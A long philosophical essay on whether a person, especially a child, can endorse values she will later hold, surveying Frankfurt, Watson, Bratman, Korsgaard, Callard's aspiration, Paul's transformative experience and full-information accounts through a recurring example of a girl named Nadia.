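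Watson therefore distinguishes two systems in a person. Her valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her beliefs about the facts, lead her to judge what she should do all things considered. Her motivational system consists of whatever moves her to act. The two overlap a good deal, because a person who is never tempted to act on a supposed value doesn't hold it. But she can also be moved to act against her own judgment. Her values are the ends and principles that she would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life.

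The cool moment matters because some desires distort judgment while they last. In the week before the deadline, Nadia may sincerely think that beating Tom is important, though she didn't think so in March and won't think so in June. If she calmly concludes that beating him is worth nothing, she is acting against her values on the evenings when rivalry keeps her at her desk. She might also conclude that some rivalry makes work more fun. That conclusion would be legitimate, since Watson allows that we can value an activity partly because we have an appetite for it, as we value dinner partly because we get hungry.

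On this account, the regress stops because nobody can step back from their whole system of values at once. Nadia can reject one value only from the standpoint of others she still accepts, and if she rejected them all, she would have no standpoint left.

This explains why she must judge from some standpoint, but it doesn't show that her standpoint is a good one. Watson accepts that upbringing can produce feelings a person doesn't endorse. Someone who learned as a child that divorce is wicked may shrink from it as an adult, even though she sees no reason to stay married. But if her upbringing also shaped her considered judgments, she could fail to notice its influence however calmly she reflected.

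Another difficulty, which Watson later acknowledged, is that people sometimes wholeheartedly do what they don't think best. Nadia might consider her rivalry with Tom petty, yet thoroughly enjoy it and have no wish to stop. Frankfurt can say that she endorses the rivalry, but Watson's original account implies that she doesn't.

### Keeping a policy

Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on intentions and plans, traces the authority of endorsement to what holds a person's life together over time. He keeps Frankfurt's idea of higher-order attitudes but replaces higher-order desires with what he calls self-governing policies, which are standing intentions about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. Nadia could adopt a policy of never counting "it would beat Tom" in favour of a design. She would still want to beat him, but she would ignore that desire when choosing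 between two kinds of arch.

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) describes one function that Bratman gives such policies. A person often has several good ways to spend her life and no reason to rank one above the rest. Committing to one settles what she should do afterwards, even though another choice would have been just as reasonable.

Bratman replies to the regress that a policy gets its authority from this organising role, so it needs no approval from a higher-order attitude. If Nadia adopts her policy in March and keeps it in June, she refers back in June to what she intended in March, and in March she was already counting on what she would do in June. On a broadly Lockean view, links like these help make someone the same person over time. A passing wish doesn't create them, however high its order. Bratman adds that the policy must not clash with her other self-governing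 policies.

This reply seems better than Frankfurt's because it identifies something that a commitment does and a mere desire doesn't. But a policy can organise a life badly. A girl who decides at twelve never to ask anyone for help may still be living by that rule at forty, having arranged her whole career around it. Policies also change. At seven Nadia means to sleep with her rabbit every night, and at thirty she means to visit her mother once a month. Each policy may represent her standpoint while she has it, but the account doesn't settle which one should be used to judge the change.

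### Being able to live with oneself

Christine Korsgaard traces people's reasons to how they think of themselves. Robison-Green (2021), in *Human Identity, Animal Identity, and Reflective Endorsement*, quotes her definition of a practical identity as "a description under which you value yourself". Nadia values herself as an engineer, a friend and a daughter. Each identity gives her reasons, and also obligations, because it rules some actions out. She can still value herself as an engineer if her wish to beat Tom only leads her to check her calculations twice, but not if it leads her to hide a weakness in her own design.

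In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard also describes a test she finds in David Hume. A disposition passes if it survives being directed at itself. Hume thought that our moral sense passes, because when we consider our habit of approving of kindness, we approve of that too. The test can also rule dispositions out. Hume thought that our ordinary powers of reasoning fail it, because applying them strictly to themselves undermines our confidence in them.

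Some dispositions do seem to pass this test too easily. If Nadia wants above all to win, she'll be pleased that she wants to win, because wanting to win helps her win. Korsgaard's own stricter version, which follows Kant, requires a person to ask of each motive whether she could will acting on it as a law. Nadia could hardly will that every engineer hide weaknesses to beat colleagues, because then nobody would trust their designs.

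Korsgaard ends the regress with an identity that nobody can give up. Nadia could stop being an engineer, but as long as she asks what she has reason to do, she is a reflective creature who needs reasons. Korsgaard concludes that Nadia must value this humanity in herself and in everyone else. Many philosophers doubt that valuing your own humanity commits you to valuing everyone else's. Even if it does, the argument leaves most of Nadia's choices open, because she could give up bridges for violins without disrespecting anyone's humanity.

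Robison-Green has a more practical worry, that people endorse false pictures of themselves. Mark thinks of himself as a writer but hasn't written a word since college. He spends his free time making furniture, yet never thinks of himself as a woodworker. Janet endorses a picture of herself as someone who loves her neighbour, and regards her constant ruthlessness at work as an alien impulse. Robison-Green thinks we learn more about people from what they reliably do. This is a good reason to distrust Nadia if she calls herself a protector of nature but hasn't been near the wetland for three years. But what people do can't replace endorsement altogether, because the unwilling addict reliably takes the drug without endorsing the desire for it.

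### Judging a value and acquiring one

Even if one of these accounts is right, reflection may be unable to give Nadia a value she lacks. Callard argues this by imagining herself with exactly three values, V1, V2 and V3. Nadia's are loyalty, achievement and the protection of nature.

If Nadia asks whether loyalty is valuable, she will answer as someone who already values it. To avoid this, she can ask whether a person who cared only about achievement and nature ought to care about loyalty too. Perhaps that person shouldn't, since friends take up evenings that could be spent on bridges or ditches. But Nadia already cares about loyalty as well as achievement and nature, so this answer gives her no reason to stop.

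Nadia might instead consider how well a value fits with her others. Callard's example is a woman who realises that, given her feminist values, she ought to value a kind of political activism that doesn't interest her. Nadia could similarly conclude that anyone who cares about wetlands ought to care about local planning policy. She would then have a new belief about what she ought to value, but she would still be bored at council meetings and still not value planning policy. Callard adds that this conclusion isn't a second-order value either. When Nadia checks whether her values fit together, the values she places on other values are among those she checks.

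The argument's first step is slightly too strong. Judging loyalty by loyal standards is biased, but it doesn't have to lead to approval. Nadia might notice that standing by one friend through every lie has made her useless to her other friends, and think less of that kind of loyalty out of loyalty to them. The last step is more convincing, because most people know what it is like to think they should care about something and still not care.

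Michael Smith gives reasoning a larger role. In a passage that Callard quotes, he writes that "systematic reasoning creates new underived desires and destroys old". An underived desire is a desire for something for its own sake. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith says that someone can look for a more general desire that would explain and justify her specific ones. If a concern for habitats would make Nadia's separate feelings about the tree, the hedge and the stream more coherent, on Smith's view reason supports having that concern, and a rational person will tend to acquire it. This is very close to value systematization, except that Smith presents it as something people do for good reasons.

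Callard's three values don't refute this. Smith can agree that Nadia's conclusion about planning policy isn't yet a desire. He only needs to say that in a rational person such conclusions tend to produce the matching desires, much as noticing strong evidence for something tends to make people believe it, and that when this doesn't happen, as at the council meetings, the person is not fully rational. People who conclude that they ought to care about something do sometimes come to care about it. A man who becomes convinced by argument that fish can suffer may find a few months later that he minds seeing one on a hook.

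Callard also adapts an argument from Galen Strawson. If Nadia's new value follows from her old ones, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, the value came to her by accident or from outside, and she didn't give it to herself. So people can't create new values by bringing themselves into line with the ones they have.

This proves less about Smith than it seems to. Nadia's concern for habitats may follow from her earlier feelings, but she didn't have that concern until she thought it through. She would now care if someone drained a marsh in another county, which wouldn't have bothered her before. That is a real change in what she wants for its own sake, even if someone who knew her well could have predicted it.

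Smith's view has more trouble when the old desires don't point to one answer. Nadia's grievances could lead her to want either as much nature as possible or the protection of existing places. If reason permits both, it didn't determine which one she came to want. Bratman could say that she settles the matter by adopting a policy. Callard considers the same kind of answer in Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the French Resistance. His choice can settle how he will live, but it can't explain how he came to care about both options, because he cared about them before he chose. Callard explains how people acquire new values by appealing to proleptic reasons, which are reasons to pursue a value that they know they only partly grasp.

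### Can a seven-year-old endorse anything?

All four accounts suit adults better than children. Frankfurt counts "all very young children" as wantons, and in *Taking Ourselves Seriously* he says that small children act on their strongest impulses without caring what sort of creature this makes them. He doesn't say at what age this ends. Peter Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment*, describes the change as gradual. Parents deal with a child who is increasingly, but not yet fully, capable of adult attitudes such as resentment, so they treat her partly as someone to reason with and partly as someone to manage.

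At seven, Nadia may already no longer be what Frankfurt calls a wanton about her rabbit. When someone tells her about the attic, she is upset partly because the rabbit will be lonely. Suppose the person promises that the rabbit will have excellent company and that Nadia won't mind about it any more. If this also upsets her, she wants to go on wanting the rabbit, and by Frankfurt's standard she cares about it. He doesn't require careful reflection, so she could meet his standard without being able to explain herself.

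Frankfurt says that a person can want a desire to move her to act only if she already has it. Nadia doesn't yet want to stand by the two women she will meet years later. At most she can want to acquire that desire, as the doctor wants to acquire a craving. So in Frankfurt's strict sense, she can't endorse her later loyalty, but she can reject her later indifference to the rabbit, because it threatens a desire she already has.

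On Watson's account, we would ask Nadia what she thinks is worthwhile. Oxford University Press' *Gary Watson* mentions a worry that his theory demands too much of children and of people with Alzheimer's disease. Few seven-year-olds can describe a good and defensible life, but Watson admits that it is something of a fiction to say that most adults can. Nadia does have part of such a view, since she thinks that cheating spoils a game and that people should keep promises. She can apply these judgments to some of her later conduct, and she might well disapprove of an adult who had promised a rabbit that she would always look after it and then stopped.

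Tamar Schapiro is more doubtful. In *What Is a Child?* (1999), she argues, on Kantian grounds like Korsgaard's, that a child has desires and makes choices but doesn't yet have a settled will of her own, because she lacks the principles that let an adult decide for herself between conflicting impulses. Schapiro compares a child to a society without a constitution, where people make demands but nobody has the authority to rule on them. Children work their way out of this condition partly by playing, because play lets them try out roles such as doctor, pirate or mother before they have to commit to one.

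If Schapiro is right, asking Nadia for a verdict on her future mostly reveals which impulse is strongest that afternoon. Adults should still ask, since a child learns to make up her mind by having to do it, but they needn't treat her answer as binding. Schapiro's view fits the finding that children's values become more stable as they get older, but it fits Nadia's love for the rabbit less well. That love looks more settled than many adults' principles, since she has had it for as long as she can remember and at bedtime it takes priority over everything else she wants.

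Agnieszka Jaworska argues in *Caring and Internality* (2007) that caring is enough to make an attitude a person's own. To care about something is to have a lasting, connected pattern of emotions and desires about it, such as fear when it is in danger, relief when it is safe and grief when it is gone. The person doesn't have to think her caring is good, or even reflect on it. Jaworska agrees with Bratman that attitudes that tie a life together over time have a special claim to represent where the person stands, but she thinks emotional attachments can do this without plans or policies. Small children can have such attachments, and she argues elsewhere that many people with dementia can too.

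By this standard, Nadia's love for the rabbit is fully hers, since her misery when it is lost and her relief when her father finds it are part of one lasting pattern. An adult who threw the rabbit away would be overriding one of Nadia's own values, not just frustrating an impulse.

Jaworska's view gives adults a reason to listen to a seven-year-old, but it doesn't make what the child says reflective endorsement. Nadia can care about the rabbit without having assessed that care, and we can't infer from her attachment whether a life of building bridges would be a good one. It is therefore probably best to ask her a narrow question, such as whether she would like to stop caring about the rabbit. If an adult asks her whether achievement is worth giving up a weekend for, she will probably try to work out what the adult wants to hear.

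## Can a person endorse a value she does not yet understand?

A seven-year-old can hardly say whether achievement is worth giving up a weekend for if she doesn't yet know what achievement is like. Adults often face the same difficulty when they take up opera, move abroad or have children partly for the sake of things they can't yet appreciate, and few of us think they should have waited until they could. Callard argues that reflection alone can't give a person a value she lacks. She thinks people can acquire one through a certain kind of work, but she first has to answer an argument that this is impossible.

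### Strawson's dilemma

Callard adapts this argument from Galen Strawson, who used it against moral responsibility. Suppose Nadia, at fourteen, wants to design bridges and finds out how much maths engineers need. If she starts to value maths for that reason, her new value follows from one she already had, so she has created nothing new. Coming to value maths would be a bigger change if she had always hated it, but we would then have to explain why she didn't give up on bridges instead. Perhaps she cared about bridges more than she hated maths, or some other value settled the matter, in which case her old values explain the result again. If nothing settled it, she came to value maths by chance and did not bring about the change herself, so Strawson would call her "merely lucky".

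Nadia might object that learning to value maths took three years and made her a different person. Callard can accept that, because the same question applies to Nadia's earlier wish to design bridges. That wish perhaps came from a still earlier wish to make things well, and we can ask whether that one followed from something older or arose by luck. Eventually we reach a Nadia who was too young to have shaped her own values.

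Callard finds two requirements behind the dilemma. The standards that apply to one self must depend on the other, or the change isn't the person's own work. The later self must also have a value that doesn't depend on the earlier self's values, or nothing is new. These requirements contradict each other only if the earlier self always sets the standards for the later one, which Callard denies.

She also thinks philosophers have drawn the wrong lesson from the familiar comparison of a person to a boat that its sailors must repair at sea. Nadia can't set aside all her values at once, just as the sailors can't step ashore. But the sailors don't have to replace each plank with one of the same shape, so they could gradually turn a rowing boat into a warship while still at sea.

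### Working towards a value

Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. She wants a good grade, as her classmates do, but unlike some of them, she would turn down a method that got her the grade without helping her to appreciate music. Most of the assigned pieces bore her, so she promises herself chocolate if she listens to the end. She arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she can't skip it for a film, and she pinches herself there to stay awake. She can't explain to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get out of all this.

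Callard calls such work aspiration, which means trying to acquire a value one only partly understands. Someone who joins a gym to acquire a taste for exercise isn't aspiring if she wants the taste only because she values her health. Someone who sets out to make a million dollars and knows exactly what she will get from it isn't aspiring either. Callard calls her ambitious in an interview with Richard Marshall, and adds that ambition can turn into aspiration. For example, a man may choose a career for reasons he fully understands, then discover how much he has to learn about what makes the work worth doing.

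Aspiration also differs from making a general goal more specific. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may not have decided between a party and a film, but he knows why he is finishing his work early. The music student isn't sure why she is taking the class, so she isn't sure why she is buying a bus pass to get there.

Callard thinks the student has a single reason for listening to music, which has two faces, and calls it a proleptic reason. The near face appeals to the person the student is now, who wants grades and chocolate. The distant face is the value of music as she will appreciate it if she succeeds. She would be claiming a love of music she doesn't have if she said she listens because music is valuable in itself, but saying she listens for the grade would make her sound like the classmates who care about nothing else. She is embarrassed that she still needs the near face and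 is trying to do without it.

In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard concludes that this conflicts with internalism, the view that people have only those reasons they could reach by sound reasoning from desires they already have. Going by her present desires alone, the student would probably do better to drop music and take psychology.

### Two outlooks in one person

While this work goes on, the student still finds an evening at the film obviously better than one at the symphony by her present tastes, but from the outlook she is trying to acquire, the symphony is better and her preference for the film is something to outgrow. Callard calls this intrinsic conflict. The student can't resolve it by adding up the reasons on each side, because what counts as a reason, and how much it weighs, depends on the outlook.

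Frankfurt might advise the student to decide which desire she wants to act on. But according to Robert Hartman's review of *Aspiration*, Callard replies that endorsing a desire doesn't necessarily make it stronger. The student can wholeheartedly endorse her desire to listen to the symphony and still fall asleep during it. Callard thinks only aspiration resolves the conflict, by gradually weakening one outlook and strengthening the other.

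She recognises that this can be a loss. Some people see their indifference to art as part of being straightforward and unpretentious, so they would have to give up something they like about themselves for something they can't yet judge. It is also unclear why anyone starts to lean towards the new outlook. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, notes that Callard admits in her conclusion that she hasn't explained this. He thinks the gap is more serious than she does, since she presents aspiration as the way people resolve such conflicts.

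### The later self as the standard

Many philosophers liken self-creation to making a promise. Joseph Raz, whom Callard discusses, compares taking up a goal to a father promising his child fireworks. The father may have been wrong to promise them, because fireworks are dangerous, but he may now have a duty to provide them. Similarly, a person who commits herself to a goal gives her later self new reasons. Callard asks why the father made the promise. If he had a reason, it came from values he already held, and if he had none, the promise was arbitrary, so the dilemma returns.

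Her own answer reverses the relation between the earlier and later selves, so that the later self sets the standard the earlier self tries to meet. Pinching herself at a concert isn't a way for a student to appreciate music, and it counts as progress only because she is trying to become someone who listens without doing it. The future doesn't have to cause the past for this to be true. The student enrols because she has glimpsed something in the music, but whether she is learning well depends on the understanding she is trying to reach.

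The student can't yet assess what she would be approving, so she doesn't give prospective endorsement in the usual sense. Callard says that aspirants hope the people they are trying to become would approve of them, rather than approving of those people in advance. This hope is closer to trust than to endorsement, which seems true to life. A beginner can practise scales because her teacher says they matter, without claiming to know that they do.

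One might object that the later self is unnecessary, since the student could take music itself as her standard. Callard replies that seeking a teacher's approval, or pinching oneself, makes sense as a response to music only in light of the full appreciation it is leading to. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the appreciation has to be the student's own. Her teacher already appreciates music in that way and could supply the standard.

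Aspirants who fail are another problem for the reversal. One of Callard's examples is Alcibiades, the Athenian politician who admired Socrates but never gave up the pursuit of honour for philosophy. If an aspirant's later self sets the standard, the later Alcibiades is the wrong judge, because he never came to value philosophy. Callard can say that the standard comes from the person he was trying to become, but that person is imaginary, so her account would be closer to hypothetical endorsement than it first appears.

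The later self's authority also depends on whether the value is good. Callard told Marshall that nobody can become bad by aspiring, because aspiration is a way of learning about value and people can't learn something false. Yet a teenager who admires a gang and works hard to become worthy of it may feel the same way as the music student. On Callard's view only the student is aspiring, but neither of them can be certain at the time whether she is.

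### Choosing in order to find out

The Yale philosopher L. A. Paul focuses on a single choice rather than the years of work that Callard considers. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration* identifies this as the main difference between Callard and writers such as Paul and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who assume that a person decides to be changed and the change then takes its course. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Ullmann-Margalit had already argued that reason doesn't govern such big decisions because they transform the person who makes them.

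Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. You can learn everything a human can know about vampires and still not know what it is like to be one. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without having it. *Transformative Experience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of tasting durian for the first time, which is unlikely to change what you care about. An experience is personally transformative if it changes your central preferences or values. Having a child is usually transformative in both ways.

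Paul thinks this is a problem for the standard rule of rational choice, which is to pick the option with the highest expected value, a weighted average like the one Nadia used to compare the tree with the lawn. Suppose Nadia, at twenty-nine, is deciding whether to have a child, and gives life without one a value of 6. Her health and income may help her estimate that parenthood has an 80 per cent chance of going smoothly and a 20 per cent chance of going badly. The expected value of having a child is then $0.8 \times V(\text{smoothly}) + 0.2 \times V(\text{badly})$, where $V$ is the value of each outcome to her. Paul assumes that Nadia finds each $V$ by imagining what living that life would be like. But Nadia has never been a parent, so she cannot fill in either $V$ or compare the total with 6. Parenthood may also change the preferences by which she would judge it, which raises the separate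 question of whether her earlier or later preferences should count.

Several philosophers argue that the calculation is possible. *Choosing to be changed* cites Pettigrew, among others, for the view that the standard model can handle values one doesn't know. Nadia could treat the value of parenthood as uncertain. If she thinks it equally likely to be 12 or 2, the average is 7, and having a child has the higher expected value. Elizabeth Harman argues that Nadia can learn enough from other people's testimony. These replies show that Nadia can do the calculation, but they rely on how parenthood has turned out for other people. Paul is interested in people who want to decide by imagining their own future lives, and Nadia can't learn from a survey of parents what parenthood would be like for her.

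Paul's solution is to choose for the sake of what she calls revelation. Nadia can't know whether she would enjoy being a parent, but she may know whether she wants to find out. *Choosing to be changed* quotes Paul as saying that "you choose it in order to discover who you'll become." Someone who would rather not discover this can rationally refuse. So Nadia can approve of the discovery before she makes it. But she still hasn't approved of a parent's values, and she could choose to find out even if she suspects she won't like the answer.

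### Choosing as the person one already is

*Choosing to be changed* replies that people can decide by consulting the practical identity they already endorse. For example, Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is considering work in a Syrian hospital. She doesn't know what it would be like or how it would change her, but she knows that she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and that gives her a good reason to go. Similarly, a man who misses a football match to sit with a bereaved friend stays because he wants to be a good friend, not because he has compared the two experiences.

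Discovery can also be a poor reason when a choice affects someone else. A husband would not be reassured to hear that his wife married him to find out what it would be like, and a child might reasonably object to having been born for the same reason. *Choosing to be changed* therefore gives curiosity a small role in most such decisions, though curiosity could break a tie for someone torn between family life and solitude.

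Paul could respond that going to Syria may change the identity Julia consults when she decides. *Choosing to be changed* answers that this shouldn't trouble Julia if she wants to act with integrity, because then she needs her decision to express what she values now, whether or not she still values it in five years.

This seems a better description than Paul's of how most people decide to have children or change careers, though Paul needn't disagree, since she allows for other kinds of reason. But it doesn't explain how Julia could endorse a new value. She goes to Syria because of values she already has. If she comes back caring about something she had never considered, we can't tell from her reasons for going whether she endorsed that. The music student is worse off, because very little in her present identity favours the symphony, and a small child has even less of an identity to draw on.

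### Does the music student want to hear music?

Wolfson complains that Callard's aspirants never seem to want the thing they are pursuing. In her example, a student respects music, feels guilty about being bored, and bribes herself to sit through it. He thinks the case looks puzzling only because Callard says the student partly grasps the value of music, then treats her as if she didn't grasp it at all.

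He offers two other descriptions. In one, the student has heard a piece that baffled and intrigued her, and has noticed that a critic heard more in it than she did. She takes the class to find out what she is missing. She already has a good reason to take it, which is that music interests her and she wants to learn more. When her enthusiasm flags, she can remember that piece. She may also decide that music isn't for her.

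In Wolfson's other description, the student has no interest in music and is only dissatisfied with herself for not appreciating it. She still has a present reason, though it is less flattering and might just as easily have led her to stamp collecting. He concludes that neither student needs a reason with a distant face. People often act on a rough idea of what they will get. For example, someone who has never eaten liver and onions can order it to see what it is like.

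Callard has a good answer to the complaint about desire. She told Marshall that a person can't try to acquire a new desire unless an old one already points her roughly towards it. So Callard can accept Wolfson's eager student. But she denies that the new desire is just a way of satisfying the old one. Socrates, for instance, tells Alcibiades, who wants to rule the world, that he really wants wisdom.

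Callard can also say that partial understanding doesn't explain everything the student does. Suppose the student finds a quartet dull, and what she understands so far supports that judgment. If she still wonders whether she is listening badly, she is deferring to a better listener. She does this even in Wolfson's version, where she suspects that the critic heard something she missed. Wolfson seems right that ordinary curiosity can motivate the student, and Callard seems right that the student measures herself by a standard she can't yet apply. But if she has both curiosity and that standard, it is doubtful that she also needs a special kind of reason.

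Wolfson's further objection is harder to answer. Callard says aspirants are "more self-oriented than they should be", because they keep checking their own progress. She also counts making a friend as a kind of aspiration. Yet people usually make friends without monitoring how well they are getting on, and someone who spends the evening doing so isn't paying much attention to her new friend.

### Ordinary reasons that change along the way

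Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, mentions that he once had intense desires to play in sandboxes and, a little later, to drive fast cars. Both desires vanished without his doing anything. The examples illustrate how much change happens to us without any effort, though he doesn't offer them as a refutation, since Callard's theory is about people who try to change.

Katsafanas's main argument concerns a desire that he deepened on purpose. He used to hate running, although he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. He set out to make himself enjoy it. Running became easier, so he had less reason to avoid it. He also began to notice pleasures he had missed, such as controlling his own fatigue. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. Katsafanas says he had ordinary reasons to run at each stage, and the balance between them changed.

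He doesn't think combining two considerations into one reason is special either. A good tennis player wants to win but also wants an opponent who might beat her, and we don't explain this by saying her reason has two faces. Being inarticulate about one's goals isn't unusual either. A man can quarrel with a friend over who was at fault without recognising his own jealousy, and he is still acting for a reason.

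Callard anticipates explanations that treat each step separately. She agrees that the promise of chocolate could explain why someone listened to one opera. If every step has only a reason like this, however, the new love of music is a by-product of the steps, not something the person was aiming at. But Katsafanas was trying to love running. A wish for fresh air explains why he went outside but not why he ran, since he could have got fresh air by walking.

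The runner might say that he expected to get more fresh air and challenge if he enjoyed running. That would explain his effort, but it would also make him like someone who joins a gym for her health, and Callard never claimed that such a person is aspiring. So the example shows that people can deliberately deepen some desires for ordinary reasons. It doesn't show that the music student is doing the same, since she would refuse a good grade that left her as bored as before. Still, Katsafanas makes it seem likely that many apparent aspirants are more like the runner.

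### What can a child aspire to?

Nadia's interest in achievement could have begun as aspiration. Suppose at eleven she joins a model-making club and sees an older girl dismantle a prize-winning bridge because one joint is ugly. Nadia likes prizes and can't see why anyone would do this, but she suspects the girl knows something she doesn't. She starts redoing her own joints and finds it tedious, but keeps going mainly because she wants the girl to think well of her. Four years later, she takes apart a joint even though nobody else will see it.

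The near face of Nadia's reason is the older girl's good opinion, and the distant face is caring whether a thing is well made. Wolfson doubts in a footnote whether we should think of children as aspirants. That seems too strong for an eleven-year-old like Nadia, though it is plausible for a toddler. Hartman raises a related difficulty. Callard thinks people deserve some credit for values they acquired by aspiring, but she also says aspiration begins before the aspirant has any control over it. A child would then get a little credit for something she did not control. Callard could avoid this by giving Nadia no credit for happening to see the older girl and some credit for the four years she spent working on joints.

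Loyalty is different because Nadia never aimed to value it. When she was eight and saved her friend a seat on the bus, she wasn't copying anyone and didn't think she was bad at loyalty and should improve. Over the years she kept secrets, made up after quarrels and visited a friend in hospital, each time for some ordinary reason, such as wanting company or not wanting to be mean. Eventually she cared about loyalty for its own sake.

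Callard's account allows for this. She accepts that many of our values go back to early childhood, when other people managed our development, and that an accident or an existing commitment is sometimes enough to explain a change. She also told Marshall she suspects that no one acquires a value entirely passively, but admitted she doesn't yet have an argument for this. Even if she is right, taking part in a change requires much less than aspiring to it. Nadia took part in becoming loyal every time she chose to stand by her friend.

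This suggests that Strawson's dilemma leaves out a possibility. Nadia's loyalty grew out of many small choices she made, none of them about loyalty. It needn't have followed from her earlier values, but it wasn't an accident in the way a change after a head injury would be. Katsafanas's account of a shifting balance of ordinary reasons describes this better than aspiration does.

At eleven, Nadia couldn't yet endorse achievement, but she had some idea of what the older girl cared about and wanted to understand it better. She never set out to become loyal, so if she approves of her loyalty at thirty, she can't add, as she could about achievement, that she was working towards it as a child.

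Nadia's love for the rabbit may have faded like the desire for sandboxes, without her doing anything to lose it. But people can also work to leave an outlook behind. Perhaps a friend laughed at the rabbit when Nadia was ten, and for several weeks afterwards Nadia made herself sleep with it shut in a drawer.

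## Would a better informed earlier self agree?

At seven, Nadia has no opinion about achievement and dislikes attics, perhaps only because she knows so little. If she had more facts and thought about them more carefully, she might approve of the woman she will become. Philosophers have developed several versions of this hypothetical test, though mostly for another purpose: to say what is good for a person, or what she has reason to do, without relying on desires that come from ignorance. Don Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), gives the example of wanting to see a man hanged and then learning that he is the defence lawyer, not the accused. The desire vanishes, and few people would call that a change for the worse.

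### Four tests

Bernard Williams's test, a form of the internalism that Callard's account challenges, changes the person least. On this test, Nadia has a reason to do something if and only if she could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from the motives she already has. (Williams argued mainly for the "only if" half.) Deliberation in his sense corrects false beliefs, so a man who wants gin has no reason to drink the petrol he mistakes for it. It also includes imagination. Nadia could discover by picturing it that she wouldn't enjoy a game her brother let her win, so even at seven she may be able to come to value achievement through deliberation. But Williams accepted that there is no fixed boundary between reasoning and inspiration or conversion, and the step from enjoying draughts to valuing difficult things in general could count as either.

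Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests desires themselves. He calls a desire rational for a person if and only if she would have it after vividly and repeatedly bringing the relevant available information to mind. Suppose that for a month Nadia's parents remind her every evening that stuffed animals don't get lonely, and take her at weekends to meet people who love their work. She might develop some interest in doing things well. She would probably still love the rabbit, because her love doesn't depend only on thinking that it has feelings. If so, Brandt's test supports her love for the rabbit at least as firmly as it supports a desire for achievement.

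Peter Railton's test uses an adviser because what an informed person wants for herself can be a poor guide for someone who knows less. crazy88 and a co-author give an example in an essay on the forum LessWrong. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look. Railton therefore identifies a person's good with "what he would want himself to want" from an informed standpoint. On this view, achievement is good for Nadia if and only if a fully and vividly informed Nadia, reasoning without error, would want the actual Nadia to want it. This adviser may love bridges but want the seven-year-old to want another game of draughts, since an interest in doing things well could start there. She may also want the child to go on loving the rabbit for a few more years, even if she no longer loves it herself.

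Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out a limit to such advice. An adviser can't reasonably want someone to desire something unless that person could rationally come to desire it, which depends on what the adviser could reliably tell her. The informed Nadia knows what it is like to have a friend for twenty years, but she can't convey much of that to a child whose oldest friend moved in next door last summer.

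Michael Smith's adviser is fully rational as well as informed. On his theory, Nadia has a reason to do something if and only if a fully rational version of her would want the actual Nadia to do it. Since Smith counts unifying one's desires as part of being rational, this adviser might recommend a concern for doing difficult things well, which covers both the draughts and the den. But she could also unify Nadia's desires by dropping the den and keeping the wish to beat people. Smith expects that all fully rational people would eventually agree about what to do in given circumstances, so at most one of these results could be right. His theory depends on that agreement, and nobody has shown that it would happen.

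### Why correct the child's desires first?

David Enoch doubts that people who base value on desire are entitled to correct the desires. Suppose the time of day were whatever your watch showed. You would have no reason to change the battery. Similarly, if things are good for Nadia because she wants them, it is hard to see why anyone should correct her desires before using them to judge what is good for her. Enoch suspects that people who do so are assuming there is already a right answer, and that corrected desires are a better guide to it.

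Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that there is something to get right, but only about what the options are really like. A desire that rests on misinformation is, in a sense, a desire for the option as the person falsely imagines it. He compares correcting for misinformation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester has her rinse her mouth between flavours and changes the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. The tester needn't know the result beforehand, or think that one flavour is better apart from anyone's liking it.

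This reply fits Nadia's refusal well, because she is rejecting an attic with a miserable rabbit in it, which will never exist. Sobel also thinks that a person needn't feel alienated from a good just because she doesn't want it yet. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes. But Sobel's argument justifies only giving Nadia an accurate understanding of her options, not making her more consistent or giving her a taste for unity among her desires, so it supports Railton's adviser more than Smith's.

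### Can one person know what every life is like?

Even an accurate understanding may be impossible, because people can learn some things, such as what parenthood is like, only by living through them. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that living one life can also make a person unable to experience another properly. In his example, an adviser who samples many possible lives can't find out what the first kiss in each would have been like, because she has already kissed someone. Similarly, an engineer who has won many prizes couldn't find out what it is like to be seven and beat her big brother for the first time.

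Perhaps the adviser could live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all her memories at the end. Sobel thought this was the most plausible model, but still found it unworkable. Remembering a life after living hundreds of others may be very different from living it. The process might drive her mad. Her opinions would also vary over time, and picking the ones she held on a particular day would be arbitrary. And if she had experienced something close to perfection, she might conclude that her ordinary self was better off dead, much as a person might despair of her life after a serious brain injury.

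The adviser's character is another problem. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices between very different lives, such as one that develops a person's intellect and one that develops her empathy. In a review of the article, Norlin (1995) contrasts these choices with choosing an ice cream. Choosing liquorice over peach doesn't change your tastes, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity is also choosing which feelings to have. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change so completely between them that she would have no character of her own from which to prefer either.

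Norlin doesn't think Rosati proves that such an adviser is impossible. He also suggests requiring only that the person know as much as she is capable of knowing. That seems sensible for an adult choosing a career, but it helps much less with a seven-year-old, who can't know what it is like to spend twenty years caring whether bridges are well made. If we give Nadia an adult's understanding, we may no longer be consulting the child, but if she knows only what a child can take in, she may reject her future because she still doesn't understand it.

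We don't need to rank every possible life to answer the question about the rabbit, though. Nadia could learn that stuffed animals have no feelings without becoming a different person. The objections are strongest when we ask whether a life of achievement would suit her, because answering that requires feelings she hasn't developed.

### Would the child listen to her adviser?

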